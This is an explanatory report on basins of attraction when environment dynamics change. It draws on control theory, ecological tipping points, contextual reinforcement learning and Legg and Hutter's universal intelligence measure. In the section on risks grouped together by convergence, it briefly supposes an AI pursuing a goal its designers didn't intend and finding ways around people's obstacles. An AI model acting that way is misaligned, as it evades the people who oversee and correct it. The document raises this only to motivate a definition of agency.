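# Widening basins of attraction across families of environment dynamics

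## Background: recovering from a disturbed state and recovering under changed dynamics

A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system ends up in the same place. A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so the whole inside of the bowl is the bottom's basin of attraction. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. Ecologists use the concept to study whether a reef or lake returns to its former condition after a disturbance, and control engineers use it to work out how far a machine can stray from its operating point and still come back.

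A basin of attraction is defined for a particular rule of motion. A ball released inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, but if the bowl is turned upside down, the same ball released from the same points rolls off the edge. A system that recovers after a push may therefore fail to recover when the rule of motion changes.

### States, rules and targets

The state of a system is the set of quantities that change as it runs, such as position and velocity. Its dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action, and a policy is the rule that picks the action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how programs learn to act from reward, Murphy (2024) assigns the policy to an agent and the dynamics to an environment, and notes that control engineers call the agent the controller and the environment the plant.

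A policy determines the action from the state, so the policy and the dynamics together form a single rule that maps each state to the next. Engineers call this combined system a closed loop, and the basin is a property of the closed loop. For example, a broom standing on its end has no basin around the upright position, because the slightest tilt grows, but it does have one when balanced on a moving palm.

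The target set is the small set of states that the system tends to reach. In the simplest case, it is a single resting point. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) defines the basin of a resting point as the set of all initial states from which the system approaches that point as time goes to infinity. If the basin contains every initial state, the point is globally stable. Control theorists call the same set the "region of attraction". *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (Valmorbida and Anderson, 2016) also explicitly requires that the motion from the starting state exist at all later times.

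Under the robust-convergence definition of optimization, a system is optimizing if it tends to evolve towards a small target set from any state in a larger basin, and keeps this tendency when perturbed on the way. The system doesn't have to intend or represent the target, so a growing tree can qualify as well as a robot.

The perturbation clause adds nothing when a perturbation moves the system to another state inside its basin, because by definition the system converges from any state in the basin. The clause adds a requirement only if "perturbation" also covers changes to the dynamics, and the definition containing the clause leaves open whether it should.

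### Moving the ball and altering the landscape

Ecologists ran into the same ambiguity. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) pictured a community of species as a ball on a hilly surface and found two accounts in the literature of how it shifts from one stable state to another. Either something moves the ball, or the landscape changes under it. For example, a single heavy harvest may push a fish stock below a threshold from which it declines to a lower stable level, while a lasting rise in the death rate may eliminate the higher stable level. Paige and colleagues describe a related contrast between pulse perturbations, which pass and leave the underlying conditions unchanged, and press perturbations, which shift a parameter and hold it there.

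A system with a policy can face three kinds of change. A push can change its state but not its dynamics, as when someone shoves a walking robot. Its dynamics can already be different when the run starts. *Contextualize Me* (2022) gives the examples of a robot with a different payload and a helicopter in a different wind. Or its dynamics can change during the run, as when a robot picks up a load halfway across the room.

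Only a change to the closed loop alters the basin. Beisner and co-authors tie resilience to the steepness and width of a basin, and say that resilience cannot change unless the model's parameters do. A push moves the state closer to the edge of the basin without changing the basin's size.

### A fixed rule that recovers from everything, until the dynamics change

Take a system whose state is a single number x, with the dynamics

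x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t).

Here u is the action and a is a constant that sets how fast the state grows or shrinks when nobody acts. The target is x = 0. Let the policy be u = −2x, which pushes against the state with twice its size. Substituting gives the closed loop

x(t+1) = (a − 2)·x(t).

Each step multiplies the state by a − 2. The state shrinks to zero only if that factor is strictly between −1 and 1, so a must be strictly between 1 and 3. At a = 3 the state stays where it started, and at a = 1 it changes sign at every step without shrinking.

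At a = 2.5 the factor is 0.5, so the state halves at each step. A run that starts at 100 goes to 50, then 25, and so on toward zero. If a disturbance moves the state to minus a million in the middle of the run, it starts halving again from there. The system recovers from every starting state and every such disturbance, so no system could do better on the test of recovery from disturbed states.

At a = 3.5, with the same policy and target, the factor is 1.5, and no start except zero recovers. A start of 1 becomes 1.5, then 2.25. Disturbing the system at a = 2.5, however strongly or often, gives no evidence of what the policy does at a = 3.5, so recovery from any state does not establish recovery under other dynamics.

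A different rule of the same form does not remove the difficulty. With u = −3x, the factor becomes a − 3, so the rule works for values of a between 2 and 4. It now works at a = 3.5 but fails at a = 1.5, where the old rule worked.

The result is all-or-nothing because the example is linear. In most systems, a change of dynamics shrinks the basin or moves its edge. For example, adding a cubic term gives the dynamics x(t+1) = a·x(t) + x(t)³ + u(t). With the same u = −2x, and for a from 2 up to 3, the basin of zero is the set of starts smaller in size than √(3 − a). Raising a from 2 to 2.75 therefore moves the basin's edge from 1 to 0.5. A start at 0.8 goes to about 0.51 and then 0.13 when a = 2, but to about 1.11 and then 2.21 when a = 2.75.

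A change of dynamics can also move the point where a system settles while leaving it stable. If we add a constant push of 1 at every step to the linear system at a = 2.5, every starting point converges to 2 instead of 0, because the system halves 2 to 1 and the push brings it back to 2. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the target set is wide enough to include 2. Valmorbida and Anderson avoid this complication by requiring the system to have the same resting point for every value of the parameters.

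### When the dynamics change during a run

Checking the basin at every fixed value of a parameter is not enough to infer what happens when the parameter moves. A system that would recover at every fixed value can fail to recover when the parameter moves, and one that would fail at some fixed values may still recover.

In the cubic example, suppose *a* jumps from 2 to 2.75. If the jump comes when the state is at 0.8, the state is then outside its basin and diverges. If the jump comes two steps later, when the state has fallen to 0.13, the state still recovers. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) describes the ecological version, in which a parameter shift leaves a system that was near one stable state in the basin of another.

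The speed of the change also matters. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, studied systems whose resting point moves as a parameter drifts from one value to another. If the resting point stays stable at every value along the way, a slow enough drift lets the system follow it, but a faster drift over the same values can leave the system behind, so that it ends up somewhere else. They call this rate-induced tipping. For systems with one state variable, they also prove that this tipping cannot happen if, at each moment, the basin of the current resting point contains all the earlier resting points on the path.

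*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) notes that abrupt switching among stable systems can produce an unstable one, and that switching which includes unstable systems can produce a stable one. The rule u = −2x illustrates the second case when a alternates between 2.5 and 3.5. Starting from 100, the state moves to 50, 75, 37.5 and 56.25, losing a quarter of its size every two steps. It converges even though half of its steps take place under a = 3.5, which would make it diverge if a stayed at that value.

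The first case needs at least two state variables in a linear system of this kind. Suppose the state is a pair (x, y). Under rule A, the new x is twice the old y and the new y is zero. Under rule B, the new y is twice the old x and the new x is zero. Either rule alone brings every starting state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the rules alternate, beginning with B, the state (1, 0) goes to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps growing without bound.

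### Families of environments

An environment family is a set of dynamics, one for each value of a parameter θ, sometimes with a probability for each. In the worked example, θ consists only of a. For physical systems, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) lists friction, elasticity and mass as parameters.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write such a family as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. The contextual version lets the transition rule and the reward depend on an additional variable, the context. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) holds the reward fixed across contexts and varies only the transitions, which is the closest match to a fixed target set under changing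 dynamics. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) has the environment draw the context at the beginning of each episode, which is the second kind of change, different dynamics from the start. Murphy distinguishes generalizing across the states of one environment from generalizing across environments, and considers both important.

B(θ) denotes the basin under one fixed dynamics. The family-wide basin is the set of starting states from which the same policy reaches the target set under every dynamics in the family, so it is the intersection of all the B(θ). Valmorbida and Anderson define a robust region of attraction this way for parameters that are unknown but constant. In the linear example with u = −2x, the family-wide basin for all a from 1.2 to 2.8 is the whole number line. Adding a = 3.5 to the family shrinks that basin to the single point zero.

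A probability distribution over the family gives a less strict measure. If a is uniformly distributed between 1 and 4, the rule recovers from any nonzero start with probability 2/3, even though the family-wide basin still contains only zero.

Requiring one and the same policy to work in every environment is much stronger than requiring each environment to be controllable by someone who already knows which one it is. The weaker requirement is met here, because a designer who knows a can choose a new rule u = −a·x for each value, which brings x to zero in one step every time.

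The line between state and parameter is partly a convention. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) writes the context as a component of the state that stays constant throughout an episode. Under this formulation, the state in the worked example is the pair (x, a), and a change of dynamics is another disturbance to the state, in the direction of a. Beisner and co-authors likewise call the choice "a matter of formulation", and count quantities that respond quickly to feedback as variables and slow or independent ones as parameters. Relabelling a does not change whether a run recovers. A start with a = 3.5 and x = 1 still diverges, although it now lies outside one large basin of (x, a) pairs instead of outside B(3.5).

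Policies differ in how they can respond to an unknown θ. A fixed rule, such as u = −2x, computes the action from the current state alone. A memory-based policy can also use earlier observations, even if its weights, the numbers set by training, never change. Murphy's notation distinguishes the internal state, which updates after every observation, from the policy parameters, which a learning algorithm adjusts more slowly. With a memory-based policy, the contents of memory are also part of the closed loop, so a fair comparison of basins must specify what the memory holds at the start.

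With memory, an agent can infer unknown dynamics from the observed effects of its actions, which is called identification. In the linear example, a single step from a nonzero state is enough to determine a. In harder cases, the evidence is noisy and comes slowly. Murphy treats the unknown parameters as a hidden variable, so an agent can keep a probability distribution over them and update it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

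In domain randomization, the designer trains a policy in simulations with randomly drawn physical parameters, so that the policy meets many dynamics before it meets the real one. The resulting policy can be a fixed rule or can use memory. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises choosing the distribution with care, since very different environments can give a learner opposing experiences. The worked example contains a simple case of this conflict. To reach zero at once from x = 1, the right action is 0 when a = 0 and −4 when a = 4, but a rule that depends only on x has to give the same action in both cases.

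Two questions remain open. The first is whether the robust-convergence definition must be restated over a family of environments, or already covers changed dynamics once the state includes enough of the world. The second is whether a policy's basin changes in kind, or only in degree, when the policy identifies the environment's dynamics and adapts to them.

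## The view that changed dynamics are one more perturbation

On the simplest view, the robust-convergence definition doesn't need restating. It applies to a whole physical system, including both the thing that steers and the thing it steers, and the state is the arrangement of everything in that system. A heavier payload adds matter to a robot's gripper, and a different wind changes how the air moves, so both change the state. On this view, when engineers say the dynamics changed, they mean that something their model left out of the state changed. Once the state includes it, the change is a perturbation like any other.

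### A ball, a barrier and a robot

A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after someone moves or kicks it, so it recovers from perturbations of its position and velocity. It does not recover if someone recuts it as a cube, which stays where it is, or if it starts above a barrier placed across the slope. Both changes alter the dynamics in a model whose state consists only of position and velocity. In a full description of the arrangement of matter, which also includes the ball's shape and the barrier, they are perturbations along further dimensions.

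A robot added to the system to get the ball to the bottom can carry the cube down or lift the ball over the barrier, so the valley, ball and robot together recover along more dimensions than the valley and ball alone. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since a cut wire can disable it and a single wrong bit in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. With the wrong bit, the system still converges reliably, but to a different target.

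Robustness in this sense depends on how many dimensions a system can recover along and how large a perturbation it can absorb along each. Neither quantity has a natural threshold, so robustness increases continuously from the ball to the robot. A machine that still works when the friction changes is more robust than one that doesn't, but not different in kind.

The gradient of optimizing systems extends down to very simple ones. In *Defining optimization*, an outline of the problem, a research group notes that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. The group accepts that even very simple systems with attractors (the dynamical-systems term for target sets) are optimizers, but finds agents more interesting.

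An advantage of this view is that nobody has to decide in advance which quantities are states and which are parameters. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of medical treatment, where the patient is the parameter that sets the dynamics because patients react differently to the same treatment. But a patient's reaction depends on the condition of organs such as the liver, which a more detailed model would count as part of the state.

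### Adding the parameters to the state

The view has an exact mathematical form. Let f_θ be the closed loop under parameters θ, so that x(t+1) = f_θ(x(t)), and let T be the target set. The new state is the pair (x, θ), and the new rule updates x as before and leaves θ alone:

(x, θ) → (f_θ(x), θ).

The new target set T\* contains every pair (x, θ) with x in T, for all θ in the family. The new basin is then

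B\* = all pairs (x, θ) with x in B(θ).

This follows because θ never changes. A run from (x, θ) is the ordinary run from x under f_θ with the label θ attached at every step, so it reaches T\* exactly when the ordinary run reaches T.

Reinforcement learning researchers already use this construction when they treat the context as a constant part of the state. The survey's definition keeps the context constant by giving zero probability to any change in it within an episode.

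The target has to include every θ. If it contained only pairs with a = 2.5, no run that began at a = 2.6 could reach it, because the rule never changes a. Recovering from a change in θ therefore means reaching T under the new θ, not restoring the old one. Similarly, a tree that loses a branch can recover by growing to full size, even if it never regrows that branch.

In a plot with θ on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis, each environment is a vertical column. A push moves the system up or down within its column, and a change of dynamics moves it sideways. For the cubic example with u = −2x, the basin is a region whose width shrinks from 2 at a = 2 to 0 at a = 3, so a sideways move can carry a state out of the basin.

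The same picture works when the resting point depends on θ, provided that the target set contains the appropriate resting point in each column. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* describes a model of plants and herbivores with two stable outcomes, one in which both survive and one with only plants. Suppose the two populations are resting together when the plants' growth rate jumps from 0.75 to 1.25. The populations have no time to adjust, so this sideways move alone puts them outside the basin of coexistence, as would a jump to any growth rate above about 1.08. The plants become so dense that the herbivores graze and grow less, which lets the plants become denser still, and the herbivores die out.

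A policy may be unable to observe θ even when θ is part of the system's state. The rule u = −a·x is a function of the enlarged state, but a controller that cannot observe a cannot apply it. The survey's definition allows both observed and unobserved contexts. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, the agent has to infer a hidden context, such as gravity or friction, from its history of interaction. If a policy has a memory, the contents of that memory are also part of the state.

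### What the size of the enlarged basin leaves out

A natural measure of how strongly a system optimizes is the size of its basin divided by the size of its target set. The following derivation of what happens to this ratio in the enlarged space is original to this report.

Let μ(A) be the size of a set of states A, and give each θ a weight w(θ), with the weights adding up to 1. The size of the enlarged basin is the weighted sum of the sizes of the separate basins, Σ w(θ)·μ(B(θ)). The target T is the same in every environment, so the size of the enlarged target is just μ(T). Dividing gives

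μ\*(B\*) / μ\*(T\*) = Σ w(θ) · μ(B(θ)) / μ(T),

where μ\* is size in the enlarged space. The ratio in the enlarged space is the average of the ratios over the family. For a continuous family, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose there are two equally likely environments and the target is a single state. One policy has a basin of 10 states in each environment. Another has a basin of 20 states in the first environment and 0 in the second. Both score 10, although the second policy fails from every start in half of the environments. (A basin of size 0 means that the dynamics carry the system away even from the target. If the target must remain a resting point, basins of 19 and 1 make the same point.)

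The score also doesn't determine the family-wide basin of the policy whose two basins have ten states each. The family-wide basin has ten states if the two basins are identical, but one if they share only the target. In the cubic example, with a uniformly distributed between 2 and 2.75, the basin's average width is about 1.56, but only starts within 0.5 of zero, an interval of width 1, recover for every a.

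The formula also requires the target to be the same size in every environment. If the basin has size 10 in both environments but the target has size 1 in one and 4 in the other, the separate ratios are 10 and 2.5, which average 6.25. In the enlarged space, the ratio is 20 divided by 5, or 4, because the environment with the larger target counts for more.

Whether averaging is acceptable depends on the purpose. The survey scores a policy by its expected return over the distribution of contexts, so excellent results in some contexts can make up for failure in others. An engineer who has to guarantee that one particular aircraft stays stable can't accept such failures, and needs a robust region of attraction instead. Valmorbida and Anderson contrast their method with earlier ones that estimate a region for each parameter value and then take the intersection. Their method finds one common region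 directly, and proves convergence inside it using Lyapunov functions that may vary with the parameter. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that falls along every run until the system reaches its resting point.

A defender of the original definition can reply that the enlarged basin B\* still shows which columns are full and which are empty, even though the ratio doesn't. The row at a given x shows every θ under which that start recovers, and the family-wide basin consists of the starts whose whole row lies inside B\*.

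This reply is correct, so the enlarged state contains everything needed to describe recovery under fixed but different dynamics. But we have to look at the columns separately to distinguish the policy with 10 and 10 from the one with 20 and 0. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, for example, penalizes unevenness. To base 2, basins of 10 and 10 score about 3.3, and basins of 19 and 1 score about 2.1. But that score cannot be calculated from the total sizes of B\* and T\*. The existing definition therefore determines which starts recover under which dynamics, but ranking policies by how reliably they recover requires a further choice about the family of dynamics. A rival view makes the class of environments part of the definition, on the ground that an agent must be able to learn which of them it is in.

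### Is the perturbation clause redundant?

Critics of the robust-convergence definition argue that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin still converges.

They are right about a single push, and changes of dynamics give the clause content only while θ is left out of the state. Once θ is included, the objection applies again, because any single change to x or θ that ends inside B\* is followed by convergence, by the definition of B\*. The requirement about changed dynamics remains as a requirement on how far the basin extends along θ. On the most favourable reading, the clause specifies which dimensions to measure the basin along.

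A basin describes only what happens when nothing further disturbs the system, so being in one doesn't guarantee recovery from repeated perturbations. In the linear example at a = 2.5, the constant push of 1 makes the state settle at 2 instead of zero, even though the state never leaves the undisturbed basin of zero. The clause therefore adds a requirement if it covers repeated perturbations.

In *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, Grim, Messina and colleagues (2003) studied controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead subject to constraints. In their examples, the system is stable when undisturbed, but arbitrarily small disturbances can prevent it from converging, even while it stays well inside the region where the controller can find a plan.

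In *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018) worked out how much repeated disturbance a basin can absorb. In their model of a fishery, an unharvested stock grows to 100 kilotonnes if it starts above 20 and dies out if it starts below. A harvest of 12 kilotonnes every three months leaves the stock cycling between about 73 and 85. A harvest of 40 kilotonnes every ten months removes fish at the same average rate, 48 kilotonnes a year, but the stock collapses. A single harvest of 40 from a full stock leaves 60, far above the threshold, but the fish don't grow back enough before the next one.

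Two fisheries can have basins of the same size and still withstand different harvests. Meyer and colleagues compared two with the same threshold, the same full stock and the same rate of return after a small loss. One grows faster at levels between the threshold and the full stock, so it can withstand larger harvests at any given interval. Harvesting also raises the threshold. With a harvest of 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock collapses if it falls below about 54 kilotonnes, rather than 20, so one additional loss of 35 kilotonnes could cause a collapse.

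Their work is also some of the best support for treating changed dynamics as one more perturbation, because it shows mathematically that a continuous range of cases connects a single push to a permanent change of dynamics. In their model of a lake, pulses of phosphorus can turn clear water murky. When the pulses are rare, the largest pulse the lake can tolerate is close to the distance from its clear resting state to the threshold. As the pulses become smaller and more frequent in the same proportion, the system approaches one with a permanently higher inflow of phosphorus. The limit on the pulses then becomes a limit on the inflow, which is a parameter.

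Repeated changes to θ can prevent recovery even when the basin fills the enlarged space. Rules A and B, for example, each bring every starting state to (0, 0) within two steps. If θ is the choice of rule, B\* contains every pair of state and rule, so no single perturbation of any kind can prevent recovery. Yet switching the rule at every step makes the state grow without bound. For a parameter that drifts, Ashwin and co-authors proved a guarantee against rate-induced tipping, but only for systems with one state variable. With more variables, as *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* notes, drift can tip the system even when every resting point on the path is inside every basin.

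Control engineers deal with continuing disturbances by including them in the definition of the basin of attraction. *Robust Regions of Attraction Generation for State-Constrained Perturbed Discrete-Time Polynomial Systems* (2018) includes a starting state only if every trajectory possible under the permitted disturbances approaches the resting point without leaving a set of allowed states. The resulting basin is generally smaller than the undisturbed one. The robust-convergence definition can do the same, but it must then state which disturbances it permits and how often they occur, not just list the system's dimensions.

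### Dimensions that inflate a basin

Another objection is that someone can make a basin as large as they like by adding dimensions to the state. For example, the state could consist of the position of a rock, which stays wherever someone puts it, and six imaginary digits, which all drop to zero at every step. If the target set is every position of the rock with all digits at zero, the basin is every position with any digits. The basin is then a million times the size of the target, entirely because of the added digits.

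Adding θ to the state doesn't have the same effect as adding the imaginary digits, because θ stays constant and the digits don't. If it did, the enlarged-state construction would be worthless. Suppose we add the ball's colour to its state, with five possible colours that don't affect how the ball rolls. The basin and the target both become five times as large, so their ratio is unchanged. More generally, the averaging result implies that, for a fixed target set, the ratio in the enlarged space can never exceed the highest ratio in any single environment.

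The objection still applies to dimensions that do collapse, even if a defender rules out imaginary digits by insisting that the state include only real physical quantities. A computer program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero is physically real. The ratio is 256 for an 8-bit variable and about 18 billion billion for a 64-bit variable. The program with the longer variable overwrites more possible values, but few people would call it a vastly more powerful optimizer.

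A better reply is that counting states is the wrong way to measure size. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that calling the basin larger and the target smaller implicitly assumes that every configuration is equally likely. The essay proposes comparing probabilities instead, so that moving into a target that was already the more probable outcome does not count as optimization. It also points out that counting fails in infinite spaces. For example, a program that computes square roots may start from any positive number and end in a small interval around the answer, but that interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive line.

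Using probabilities removes the rock's advantage if the six digits are almost always zero, because the target then already has nearly all the probability. It also gives a sensible result for the program, because resetting the variable then counts as work only if something scrambles it.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on the distribution over θ, as it does for any other dimension. Adding easy environments to a family raises a policy's average, though never above its best single result. Even "uniform" is ambiguous, because it depends on which quantity is uniformly distributed. The recovery probability of 2/3 for the rule u = −2x assumed that a is uniformly distributed between 1 and 4. If 1/a is instead uniformly distributed between 1/4 and 1, the probability is 8/9. The policy, the dynamics and the possible values of a are the same in both cases, and the definition of an optimizing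 system doesn't determine which distribution to use.

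## The view that steering must be defined over a class of environments

A rival view accepts that the robust-convergence definition describes optimizing systems but denies that it describes agents. On this view, an agent is an optimizing system that also learns. It can steer any world in a class of possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. For example, someone driving a rented car doesn't know at first how sensitive the brakes are, but finds out within a few minutes and still reaches their destination.

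Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached a similar position from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, many of which stress learning and adaptation. They inferred that intelligence is the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that nobody could completely anticipate, rather than with a fully known environment. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agency requires control and that systems acquire control by learning.

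### Why convergence alone groups AI with pandemics

The case for the stricter concept starts with the different risks that the robust-convergence definition groups together. A pandemic tends towards widespread infection from many first outbreaks, and runaway warming tends towards a hotter climate from many starting temperatures. The definition counts both as optimizing systems, along with an AI that pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. These dangers need very different remedies, so a concept that covers all of them is little help in addressing any one of them.

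On this view, the AI differs from the climate in how it responds when the rules change. If people cooled the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, nothing in the climate would search for another way to heat it, whereas a capable AI might find a way around an obstacle.

The class view's criterion separates AI from a warming climate more clearly than from a pandemic. A single bacterium can't work out how to survive a new antibiotic, but a population of bacteria can evolve resistance over many generations and keep spreading. Some supporters of the class view regard evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning.

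Success across a class of environments is also easy if the class is narrow. A ball in a valley reaches the bottom whether gravity is strong or weak. Because the strength of gravity is a parameter of the dynamics, the ball steers a family of universes without any information about which one it is in.

Success across a class does not always require learning in the ordinary sense. Supporters of the view use "learning" to mean only that the environment is unknown at the start, and they assume nothing about what goes on inside the agent. The rule u = −2x succeeds for every a from 1.2 to 2.8, although it does not use past observations. A policy has to gather information only if no policy that ignores the past can succeed across the whole class.

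### Counting the tasks that one system can solve

Another proposal derives a measure of breadth from the robust-convergence definition. A task is an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target. The object's generality increases with the number and diversity of tasks it solves, and with how quickly and robustly it solves them.

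This proposal credits an object only with the difference it makes. A robot that carries a ball over a barrier solves a task, because the ball would otherwise have stayed behind the barrier, but a robot that watches a ball roll down an open valley does not, because the ball would have rolled down anyway.

Defenders of the original definition like the proposal but point out that the object must get its target from somewhere. Suppose a robot moves a vase to whatever coordinates someone has typed into its memory. Strictly speaking, each setting of the memory makes a different object, so no single object solves all the tasks. One remedy is to assess the function that takes a target and returns the robot set up for it. Another is to put the coordinates in the environment, where the robot can read them.

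These defenders add that the object should solve each task in a reasonably broad range of environments. They therefore agree that breadth matters for general intelligence, but they don't require it of an optimizing system.

The number of tasks alone is a poor measure of generality. If the robot accepts positions on a one-metre-square table to the nearest centimetre, it solves about 10,000 tasks. If it accepts them to the nearest millimetre, it solves about a million, but few people would call it a hundred times as general. The measure has to depend mostly on how diverse the tasks are, and the proposal doesn't define diversity.

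### One policy for each environment, or one for all

The condition that the agent doesn't know which environment it is in has an exact form. Let B_π(θ) be the basin of policy π under the dynamics θ, and compare two statements about a starting state x:

- For every θ, there is a policy π such that x is in B_π(θ).
- There is a policy π such that, for every θ, x is in B_π(θ).

The statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", but the first is far weaker because it lets the policy depend on θ. The second requires a single policy, chosen before anyone knows θ.

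Suppose a is either 1.5 or 3.5 in the linear example. The weaker statement holds for every x, because a designer who knows a can use u = −a·x. But a rule of the form u = −kx recovers at a = 1.5 only if k is strictly between 0.5 and 2.5, and at a = 3.5 only if k is strictly between 2.5 and 4.5, so no single k works for both.

Legg and Hutter argue that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Deep Blue's engineers could perhaps have written a program that played well for each variant of chess. That would satisfy the weaker statement, but the engineers would be doing the adapting.

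An adaptive controller automates the engineers' part. The encyclopaedia article *Adaptive Control Theory* describes a designer who can't find one controller that works in all conditions but can find a set with at least one that works in each. If the designer builds a device that selects the right one, the selector and the controllers together form a single policy that works in all the conditions.

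The article distinguishes three grades of success over a set of tasks. A controller is potentially adaptive if, from its current state, it can adapt to any one of the tasks. It is compatibly adaptive if it keeps that ability after any sequence of the tasks. It is jointly adaptive if adapting to one task eventually leaves it adapted to all of them at once. A shoe that moulds itself to the first foot it holds is potentially adaptive to many feet, but it may never fit a second foot as well.

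The family-wide basin is closest to potential adaptation because it concerns one run under one unknown but constant θ. A policy could have a very large family-wide basin when its memory is empty and a much smaller one after a month in a single environment. Coping with a series of environments therefore requires a stronger condition, which must specify what the policy's memory may contain when each new environment begins.

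### Three restatements of the definition

The simplest restatement covers the worst case by replacing the basin B(θ) with the family-wide basin and requiring that basin to be larger than the target set.

A milder restatement asks how likely the system is to recover from a given start:

p(x) = the total weight w(θ) of the environments in which x is in B(θ),

where the weights add up to 1. It then needs a cut-off, such as p(x) of at least 0.95.

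The remaining restatement scores a policy by adding up its value in each environment, with some environments weighted more than others. This score ranks policies but doesn't by itself determine which of them qualify as agents.

Suppose a robot has to return to its dock from one of ten starting places, numbered outwards from the dock. The floor is carpet with probability 1/2, tile with probability 1/4 and ice with probability 1/4. A policy's value on each floor is the share of the ten places from which the robot gets back. The numbers below are invented.

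| Policy | Basin on carpet | Basin on tile | Basin on ice | Places that recover on every floor | Probability of recovery from place 6 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Q | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| R | 1–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The winner is different under each restatement. P is best in the worst case, Q is most likely to recover from place 6, and R has the highest score. The probability of recovery also depends on the starting place. From place 3, P always recovers, Q recovers with probability 0.75, and R recovers with probability 0.5.

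A rule can recover with probability 1 and still fail in the worst case. If a is uniformly distributed from 1 to 3 inclusive, the rule u = −2x recovers from every start with probability 1. But it fails at a = 1 and a = 3, so its family-wide basin contains only zero. An engineer would probably not mind these two isolated failures, but would care that recovery becomes extremely slow near them.

The weighted score equals the probability p(x) when every run begins at x and the value is 1 for recovery and 0 for failure. In the table, the score is the average of p(x) over the ten places.

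All three measures can be calculated from the enlarged basin of (x, θ) pairs, so the same runs recover under the class view as under the original definition. The class view also requires one policy's basin to extend across a stated range of θ.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known weighted score is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

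- π is the agent. It takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and chooses the next action, possibly at random.
- μ is an environment. It gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π receives in μ.
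- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine.

Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose to weight by simplicity because they wanted to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

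Deep Blue scores very low under this measure because it earns a high reward in chess, a single environment with a small weight, and little in the others. A crude learner that records which action earned the most after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment.

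To apply the measure to basins, we have to turn reaching a target into a reward. Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the target and no reward afterwards. V is then the probability that the system reaches the target, including runs in which it later leaves.

Suppose instead that the environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) at each step k that the system spends in the target. A system that arrives at step 1 and stays receives a total of 1, while one that arrives at step 4 and stays receives only 1/8. A policy that spends three steps identifying its environment would lose most of its reward, even though its basin might be just as large. The original definition requires only that the system reach the target, so a reward-based restatement adds a preference for speed.

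### Choosing the family and the weights

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a narrow family by including every computable environment. The worst-case restatement can't use this family. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that it includes a "hell" environment, which gives no reward whatever the agent does. No policy succeeds there, so none succeeds in every environment. A worst-case definition has to exclude environments where success is impossible. It also has to deal with traps, where one wrong early action permanently rules out success.

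A weighted score still works when the class includes hopeless environments, but it depends heavily on the weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a one-bit change can reverse the ranking of Q and R. The formula gives the weights in the table if the shortest programs for carpet, tile and ice have one, two and two bits, respectively. If carpet took two bits and tile one, their weights would swap. R's score would then fall from 0.60 to 0.40, below Q's, which would stay at 0.475.

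Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be as large as one likes. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximizes the score for a given set of weights. In one possible environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If another set of weights gives this environment 99.9% of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.001 under those weights, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

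They also proved that for any policy a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The weights favour an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives no further reward once it deviates.

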